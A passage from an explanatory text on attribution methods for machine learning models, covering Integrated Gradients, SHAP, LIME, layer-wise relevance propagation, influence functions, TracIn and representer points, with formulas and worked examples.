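Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line. Usually 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number needed depends on how jagged the function is along the line, not directly on the number of features. Users can check whether they have used enough points by adding up the scores and comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$.

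Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance and gives a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its feature scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrating along many other paths from $x'$ to $x$ would give methods with all these properties. The straight line is the only single path for which two features with interchangeable roles and equal values always get equal scores.

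Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. The network did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds, so it could not distinguish these atoms.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The earlier sections used Shapley values to divide credit among training examples. The same formula can divide it among features. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their values. The score of feature $i$ is

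$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values. One of its examples is a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the second lowers it by 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. Occlusion gives each symptom −3, because removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

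Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up scores for the features that are present, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores plus a constant equal the prediction. A missing feature gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score can't fall.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. Sampling random orderings of the features gives an estimate, but each ordering takes about $d$ evaluations, so 100 orderings of 30,000 features take about 3 million. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many.

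Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores at once. It switches random sets of features on and off, records the outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them by least squares. A set $S$ counts with weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

With 10 features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression on all subsets with these weights gives the Shapley values, provided the attributions must add up to the exact total. In their tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling feature orderings. They still used 50,000 samples to explain an MNIST digit with 784 pixels.

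### LIME

Kernel SHAP adapts the regression in LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME first describes the input in units a person can read, such as the presence or absence of a word, or of a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. It then blanks out random sets of these units, runs the model on each altered input $z$, and finds a simple model $g$ that minimises

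$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ lists which units are present, and the coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as $z$ moves away from the original input, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing only ten units.

A text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the most important words in its prediction for one message included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

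Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. They also acknowledge that the chosen units may be unable to express the reason for a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible for the label. The model's function may also curve too much near the input for any weighted sum to fit it well, although LIME can report how good the fit is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling as another source of uncertainty.

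### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bley and colleagues used on their rewritten k-NN, starts with the output as the total relevance and passes it down one layer at a time. In the basic rule, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

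Apart from any relevance that goes to the learned offsets, the total stays the same from layer to layer. But the denominator can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit with relevance 1, the basic rule gives them relevances of 50 and −49. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) compares several proposed alternatives to this rule. They give quite different results for this unit.

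| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| ε-rule: add 0.1 to the denominator | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| γ-rule: increase positive contributions by 25% | 4.6 | −3.6 | 1 |
| αβ-rule: divide 2 among positive and −1 among negative contributions | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule: use positive contributions only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Samek and colleagues say that no single rule suits every model and dataset. Nyiri and Gibaru propose a rule that divides by the number of inputs instead. This removes the small denominators and the settings, but it preserves the total only up to a constant factor.

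In a network whose only non-linear step is relu, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input, provided the denominator includes the offset. Each unit's relevance divided by its activation then equals the gradient with respect to that unit. LRP can therefore saturate too, although Sundararajan and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid saturation. In their one-feature example at $x = 2$, the hidden unit is off, so the constant 1 gets all the relevance and the feature gets none. The other rules in the table don't help, because a unit that is off contributes nothing.

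LRP also lacks implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs with the values 2, 3 and 4, using a rule that divides relevance equally between the two sides of each product. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function and its output of 24 are the same in both cases. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, with zero as the baseline, give 8 to each input.

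### Cost as the number of features grows

Methods that use gradients or relevance need access to the network's weights, but more features increase their computation only by making the network larger. Methods that use only outputs also work on a model that users can query but not inspect, but they need a lot of computation when there are many features.

| Method | Work for one explanation | With 30,000 features | Scores add up to |
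|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 gradient | 1 gradient | No fixed total |
| LRP | 1 modified backward pass | 1 backward pass | The output, under some rules |
| Integrated Gradients | $m$ gradients | Often 20 to 300 gradients | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Occlusion | $d + 1$ outputs | 30,001 outputs | No fixed total |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ outputs | About $10^{9031}$ outputs | $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ |
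| Shapley values from 100 orderings | About $100d$ outputs | About 3 million outputs | $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ |
| LIME | One output per sample | Depends on the number of units, not pixels | No fixed total |

### Four answers for one prediction

Even when cost is no obstacle, the methods can disagree about a function simple enough to understand completely. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the smaller of their collateral $x_1$ and their income $x_2$, both in suitable units:

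$$f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2).$$

An applicant has collateral of 1 and income of 3, so the score is 1. The baseline is $(0, 0)$.

The gradient at $(1, 3)$ is $(1, 0)$, because only collateral limits the score, and gradient × input is also $(1, 0)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$ as well, because collateral is the smaller value all along the path $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If collateral is added first, the score stays at 0 until income is added, so income is credited with the whole increase of 1. In the other order, collateral gets that credit, so the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Occlusion gives $(1, 1)$, because removing either feature reduces the score to 0.

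| Method | Collateral | Income | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | How does the score respond to a small proportional change in each feature? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | Which feature drives the rise as both grow together from the baseline? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does each add on average, if they arrive one at a time in random order? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | How much is lost if this feature alone disappears? |

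LIME's attributions depend on its settings. Suppose it uses each of the four on/off combinations once and multiplies a combination's weight by $a$ for each blanked feature. Each feature's attribution is then $1/(1+a)$. This equals the Shapley value of 0.5 when the weights are equal ($a = 1$) and approaches the occlusion value of 1 as $a$ shrinks towards zero.

The gradient is useful to an applicant who wants a higher score because it correctly shows that extra income won't help. A lender worried about what would happen if the applicant lost her job would do better to use occlusion. The occlusion scores add up to 2, twice the prediction. This is not a mistake, because each describes a separate loss, and the prediction would still fall only to 0 if the losses happened together.

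Requiring the scores to add up to 1 would rule out $(1, 1)$ but allow $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and any other pair with that sum, such as $(0.3, 0.7)$. In a network with 784 input pixels, giving every pixel 1/784 of the output would also meet the requirement but explain nothing. The uniqueness proofs don't settle which result to prefer because they start from different requirements. One applies to methods that follow a single continuous path, and the other to methods that treat each feature as either present or absent. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this minimum function and call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

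### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can change the attributions as much as changing the method can. Suppose the lender replaces $(0, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$, an applicant with the same collateral but no income. The prediction is the same and both baselines have a score of 0, but Integrated Gradients now gives $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Collateral no longer differs from the baseline, so income accounts for the whole change in score. Shapley values also become $(0, 1)$.

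Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores describe the prediction itself and not its difference from some other prediction. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal. For example, a model's output for "elephant" might be zero on a photograph of a microscope with tiny, carefully chosen changes, but using that photograph as the baseline could introduce features of the microscope into the explanation. For object recognition, they suggest a black image or one made of noise. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a list of zeros, which corresponds to no real text.

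With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to every black pixel, because it multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$. This is a drawback on MNIST, where the digits are white on a black background. For example, the black gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the pixels in that gap always get zero attribution.

Using the average input as the baseline causes a similar problem for tabular data. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so an applicant with an average income gets zero for income however heavily the model weights it. That zero is correct if she wants to know what makes her different from other applicants. If she wants to know why the lender refused her, a typical successful applicant would be a better baseline.

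### Replacing missing features independently or conditionally

Many implementations avoid a single baseline by filling in the missing features with values from training data. There are two ways to do this, and researchers disagree about which is right. *Independent* replacement draws the missing values without regard to the features that remain. *Conditional* replacement draws only values that could occur together with them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally,

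$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S],$$

where $z_S = x_S$ means that the features in $S$ keep their values. For computation they then offer independence as a simplifying assumption. The two versions agree if the features really are independent, and otherwise they can differ greatly.

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and are always equal in real data. One model computes $x_1$ and another computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$, so they make identical predictions for every state that can occur. At the state $(1, 1)$, the models' Shapley values are as follows.

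| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | $(11, -10)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

The case for independent replacement rests on the first row, where the model ignores $x_2$ and $x_2$ should therefore get zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this among the standard requirements for attribution and calls it "dummy". Conditional replacement violates it because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. If $x_2$ were an applicant's nationality, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

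Supporters of conditional replacement can point out that the scores of 11 and −10 in the second row depend on what the model would do in off-distribution states such as $(1, 0)$, so they may describe behaviour that no applicant will encounter. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about the mixtures of state and baseline that Shapley values require.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the explanation. Independent replacement suits someone inspecting the function, for instance to find out whether it uses a forbidden feature, while conditional replacement suits someone who wants to know which information accounts for predictions in the real population. The scores add up under either choice, as every row above totals 1.

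Conditional replacement is also much harder with many features. Just 20 fixed yes-or-no features can take over a million combinations of values, and most training sets contain few or no examples of any given combination. In practice, a second model has to generate the missing values, and its errors affect the explanation.

### Relevance through attention

Recent work concentrates on *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, which process an input as a sequence of tokens. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens. Each token gets a weighted average of lists of numbers, called values, computed from the tokens it can draw on. In matrix form,

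$$O = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $V$ holds the values, and the weights $A$ depend on how well one token's query in $Q$ matches another's key in $K$. The softmax step turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $d_k$ is the length of each query.

The attention weights $A$ only partly explain a prediction. They omit the values and all the other layers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that different attention weights can produce almost the same prediction. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers, but it still omits the values and the non-attention layers.

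LRP can follow relevance through the whole network if it has rules for the product $AV$ and for softmax. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats $A$ as fixed and sends all the relevance through $V$. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. It then passes the attention weights' half back through softmax, using the gradient. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), this softmax rule does not preserve the total relevance. The justification for the rule is that softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of the output doesn't come from the inputs.

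Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests on the methods twice, first removing the most important parts of the input first, then starting with the least important. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, and higher is better. The first column is for a transformer that classifies photographs. The others are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa 2, classifying film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

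| Method | Photographs | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

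AttnLRP came first in every column, but not always because of how it handles attention. On photographs, it used the γ-rule to reduce noise from shattered gradients. When Achtibat and colleagues added the same rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so AttnLRP's new attention rules added only 0.13. The attention rules mattered much more on text, where neither method used the γ-rule.

A later test by You et al. was less favourable. It compared attributions with occlusion scores for BERT, an older and smaller language model. On short film-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Treating the attention weights as fixed helped most in the middle and later layers. In a small network without softmax, changing only the order of the matrix multiplications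 reduced the correlation between two sets of AttnLRP scores to 0.79.

You et al. treat occlusion as the reference, but it did worse than two other methods in their own removal tests on the longer reviews. Ranking tokens by occlusion scored 3.14 on a test similar to that of Achtibat et al., compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. A long review may express the same opinion several times, so that removing one word changes the prediction little. An attribution that disagrees with occlusion may describe the contribution of such words more accurately.

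Work from 2026 mostly applies or extends these rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes the scores as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens while models that handle text and images generate answers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software already records, so each new architecture doesn't need its own implementation.

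The most direct recent measurements are in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which examines transformers whose input features are the activity of genes in a cell. LRP was the most faithful method on every architecture tested. In three comparisons, it scored 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14, while attention rollout scored 0.02, 0.00 and 0.89. In a further model, replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with one that holds the weights fixed hardly changed the ranking of genes within the same cell (correlation 0.999). The choice of rule, which mattered so much on BERT, may therefore not matter for every model. The results on LLaMa 2 and BERT also may not hold for the largest models of 2026, which are far larger.

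### Scoring groups of inputs

Some disagreements between methods disappear when features are scored as a group. In the lender's minimum function, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give collateral and income a score of 1 as a group. The two features that are always equal also get 1 as a group, in both models and under both kinds of replacement, as long as their replacement values come from the same real example.

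Scoring groups of features also takes less computation. For a 2,000-token document, occlusion needs 2,000 extra runs if it removes one token at a time, but only 40 if it removes whole paragraphs. You et al. also support using groups by citing a theoretical result that scores for single features cannot faithfully explain certain functions of correlated inputs.

The choice of groups affects what the explanation can reveal. A score for a paragraph doesn't show which sentence mattered. If one sentence raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the paragraph may get a score of zero. Paragraphs and image patches are easy to recognise, but a table of 784 laboratory measurements has no obvious divisions. Grouping highly correlated measurements would reduce the number of impossible states, although a doctor may find the resulting groups hard to name.

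### From inputs to internal features

LRP assigns relevance to every unit it passes through, so one backward pass also shows which internal units contributed to a prediction. Occlusion would need a separate set of runs for each layer. But a high relevance score doesn't show what a unit represents, and the unit may combine several features.

Achtibat and colleagues investigate a unit by collecting the texts that activate it most and using AttnLRP to find the words responsible. They also check which vocabulary entries its outgoing weights favour. The language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant units responded to texts about cold weather. When they switched off that unit and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The units can therefore affect the output, but because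 both were changed at once, it is unclear how much the first contributed to "Arctic". Amplifying a unit far beyond its normal range may also put the network in a state unlike those it normally reaches.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study language models' mistakes. It explains the difference between the scores of two possible tokens, for example a wrong answer and the right one. Evidence that supports both equally cancels out, as a feature does in k-NN when the input's value is equally far from those of both classes' examples. The method also records how much relevance passes between each pair of embeddings in neighbouring layers, which produces a graph that traces the difference from the output back to the input tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes outputs to a model's weights as well as its embeddings. These explanations describe more of the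 computation, but they are also longer. The layers of a 12-layer model output 24,000 embeddings for a 2,000-token input, so the graph has to be reduced to the parts worth showing before a person can inspect it.

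## Explaining a neural network's prediction by training examples

A trained network does not store its training examples, so explaining a prediction by examples requires going back to the training set. The simplest way is to show the examples whose embeddings are closest to that of the new input. The network represents these examples similarly to the input, but they may have had little influence on the prediction. Other methods estimate what each example contributed during training, but these estimates are harder to compute and check.

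### Choosing a layer and a distance

Each layer gives a different embedding, so an input's nearest neighbours depend on which layer is used. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri compared layers by how often the label of the nearest training example matched the network's prediction. They used cosine distance and 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. From the first layer to the last, agreement rose from 96.2% to 99.8% on MNIST and from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

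We should expect this rise, because early layers still represent colours and edges, while the last layer of a classifier usually outputs the class scores, so two inputs with the same prediction tend to be close there. But the last layer represents a photograph with only about ten numbers, so the photograph may share little with its nearest neighbour except the class. On CIFAR-10, the nearest example in the second-to-last layer had the label the network predicted 87.7% of the time, almost as often as in the last layer, and the second-to-last layer keeps more of the detail that could make a neighbour informative. Even in the last layer, the nearest example's label differed from the network's prediction in about one case in eight, and such an example would be a puzzling explanation.

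The choice of distance also affects which training examples are nearest. Suppose a state has the embedding (1, 0) and two training examples have (10, 0) and (1, 1). The nearest example is (10, 0) by cosine distance, because it points the same way, and (1, 1) by Euclidean distance. If the next layer computes a weighted sum, the example at (10, 0) has scores ten times as large as the state's, so the network may be far more confident about that example. Whichever distance the designer chooses, hubs can appear among the neighbours of many unrelated states.

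### Removing the neighbours

Yadav and Chaudhuri then checked whether the neighbours had affected the predictions. For each of 500 test images per dataset, they removed the $k$ nearest training examples, with $k$ from 1 to 20, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. The predicted class changed for between 0.6% and 1% of the MNIST images and between 19.5% and 23.4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

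Removing one neighbour and retraining changed one in five CIFAR-10 predictions, but the removal may not have caused all of those changes. Removing 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than removing one, and the loss fell for about 70% of the images after the removal. Training also starts from random weights, so a new network can disagree with the old one even on identical data. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control run in which they retrained with nothing removed, so it is unclear how many changes came from the missing neighbours. They suggest that the remaining examples contained enough information to replace the ones they took out.

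### Resembling a state and causing its prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that comes with a search for training texts similar to its output. The paper states that the model represents these texts similarly to the output, and explicitly makes no claim about whether they influenced it. Users could easily miss this distinction, because a text that resembles the output looks like its source.

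*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives cases where training images that resemble a test image make a model less likely to classify it correctly, or where images that don't resemble it help. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of 7s made it less likely to recognise a particular test image as a 7. Koh and Liang also trained two models on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. In the first, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, nearby fish mostly helped the model recognise a test fish and nearby dogs mostly hurt. In the second, an image network with only its last layer retrained, some dogs were among the images that helped most in recognising the same fish. A dog image can help by shifting the network's boundary between the classes, even if it looks nothing like the fish.

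They also showed that a prediction can depend on a single training image. For 57% of the 591 test images that the network classified correctly, they could reverse the prediction by making an imperceptible change to one training image and retraining the last layer.

### Deriving the influence of one example

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L(z, \theta)$ its loss on example $z$, and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Gradients in this section are with respect to the weights, unlike those used to attribute a prediction to input features.

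Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient of the total is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0,$$

where $R$ is the average training loss. Now write $\hat\theta_\epsilon = \hat\theta + \Delta$. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, for a small $\Delta$ the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Ignoring products of small quantities leaves

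$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The loss on a test example $z'$ therefore changes by about

$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

A positive number means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helping. Compared with a plain similarity score, this formula gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, because their gradients are large. It also accounts for the other training examples through $H^{-1}$. If their loss curves sharply in some direction, removing one example can't move the weights far in that direction.

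The formula can be wrong even for a model with one weight. Suppose the training values are {0, 0, 3}, the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input, and the loss is half the squared error. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 1, and $H = 1$. For a test value of 0, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The training gradients are $1 - 0 = 1$ for each 0 and $1 - 3 = -2$ for the 3.

| Removed value | New mean | New loss | True change | Estimated change |
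|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | $\frac{1}{3} \times (-2) = -0.67$ |
| One of the 0s | 1.5 | 1.125 | +0.625 | $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 = +0.33$ |

The signs are right, but the estimate makes the 3 twice as important as a 0. Removing a 0 actually has the larger effect. The estimate divides by 3 although the new mean is taken over only two values, so it understates how far the mean moves, which is $-1$ without the 3 and $+0.5$ without a 0. It also treats the test loss as linear in the mean, but the loss curves upwards. This curvature reverses the ranking because it shrinks the fall in loss from removing the 3 and enlarges the rise from removing a 0.

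Both errors shrink as the data grow. With 200 zeros and 100 threes, the mean is still 1. Removing a 3 changes the loss by −0.00667, and the estimate agrees to three significant figures. Removing a 0 changes it by 0.00335, and the estimate is 0.00333. One example's effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, because it comes from the squares of small changes and from using $n$ in place of $n-1$.

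Influence can also show which data are missing. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, to predict whether about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misclassified many children. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

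### What goes wrong in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A network usually meets neither condition. A two-weight version of the last model, which predicts $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, shows one consequence. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good, so the loss is flat in one direction, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

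has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards, which can give an estimate the wrong sign. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that for modern networks the basic formula is therefore undefined.

The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $H$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two-weight model gives −0.663 for the 3, close to the −0.667 of the one-weight model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also describes replacing $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative.

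With these changes, the formula no longer estimates the result of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) finds that it instead approximates where the weights would end up if we started from the trained weights and raised the loss on one example, while penalising any change in the weights and in the network's outputs on the training data. This describes the example's effect on the network we have, but retraining from scratch might produce a quite different network. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation because earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks.

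Koh and Liang got a more encouraging result in their own test on a network, where the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But that network had only 2,616 weights, and they started retraining from the trained weights, so retraining was unlikely to produce very different ones.

The Hessian's size is another difficulty. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store on most computers, let alone invert. Programs therefore compute only the product of $H^{-1}$ and one gradient, a list of numbers they can reuse for every training example. A method called LiSSA approximates this product in small random steps, but Zhu and Cangelosi say it often needs thousands of them. Another method, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent of one another and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two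 much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces $10^{12}$ entries to about 2 million.

### Following the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by tracking how the test loss changes during training. If the network trains on one example at a time, their method, TracIn, credits the change in test loss at each step to the example used in that step. The credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, which similarly adds up small changes along a path between two inputs.

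A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so the test loss falls by approximately $\eta \nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta)$. Following every step would mean replaying the whole of training. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z, \theta_c) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_c).$$

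In the example with {0, 0, 3}, a single checkpoint at $\theta = 1$ with $\eta = 1$ gives the 3 a score of −2 and each 0 a score of +1. These scores are in the same ratio as those from influence functions because $H = 1$.

TracInCP needs one gradient for each example at each checkpoint. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and nine checkpoints, that is 450,000 gradients, but they can be stored and reused. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that if each example's gradients are joined into one long vector, nearest-neighbour search can find the training examples with the highest scores. The result is again a list of neighbours, but the search compares gradients instead of embeddings.

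Training usually processes examples in batches, so there is no exact way to divide a step's effect among the examples in a batch. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption that training uses one example at a time unrealistic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at single steps, so most of the practical error probably comes from using only selected checkpoints.

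They argue that when the data contain near-copies, it is better to ask how training on an example affected the prediction than what would happen if the example were removed. Suppose a training set has 50 almost identical photographs of one church. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence near zero, even though the network learned to recognise the church from them. TracIn gives each photograph credit for the training steps that used it. But someone deciding whether to delete one of the photographs would still need to know that removing it makes almost no difference.

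The TracIn paper tested the scores by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranking all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained over 80% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method described next. All three methods used only the network's last layer. A mislabelled image is an outlier that the network has to memorise, so this test doesn't show which method best explains the prediction for an ordinary input.

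### Writing the output as a sum over examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, express a prediction as an exact sum over the training examples. Their method applies to the last layer, which multiplies the embedding $h(x)$ by weights $\theta$ to give a class score. Training must add a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the average loss and reach a point where the gradient for these weights is zero. That condition is

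$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}\, h(x_i) + 2\lambda\theta = 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the score for example $i$. Solving for $\theta$ and multiplying by $h(x)$ gives

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}.$$

An example therefore has a large effect on the score if its embedding is similar to the state's and the network still fits it poorly. A negative $\alpha_i$ means similarity to the example lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues used such examples to investigate why a network had classified an antelope as a deer. They found many training images that contained both an antelope and another animal but were labelled as the other animal.

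Most networks don't satisfy the condition, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty added, training it to reproduce the original network's outputs. For a trained CIFAR-10 network, the whole procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation with the original outputs was almost 1. The sum is exact for the refitted layer, but it treats the embedding as fixed, so it leaves out the training examples' effect on the earlier layers.

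The contributions also depend strongly on $\lambda$. In the {0, 0, 3} model, where every example has an embedding of 1, $\lambda = 0.05$ gives a prediction of 0.91. The 3 contributes 6.97 and each 0 contributes −3.03. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the prediction is 0.99, but the contributions are 67 and −33. The two models are nearly the same, so the size of a contribution doesn't measure the example's effect.

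### Combining gradients from several networks

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) judges attributions by how well they predict the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the data. A direct method is to train thousands of such networks and fit a score for each training example, much as Kernel SHAP fits a score for each feature. TRAK approximates this with far fewer networks.

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. Each example's gradient then plays the part of its input features in a logistic regression.
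2. Multiply the gradients by a random table of numbers, which shortens them from millions of entries to a few thousand, say, while roughly preserving the products between them.
3. Use a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from logistic regression.
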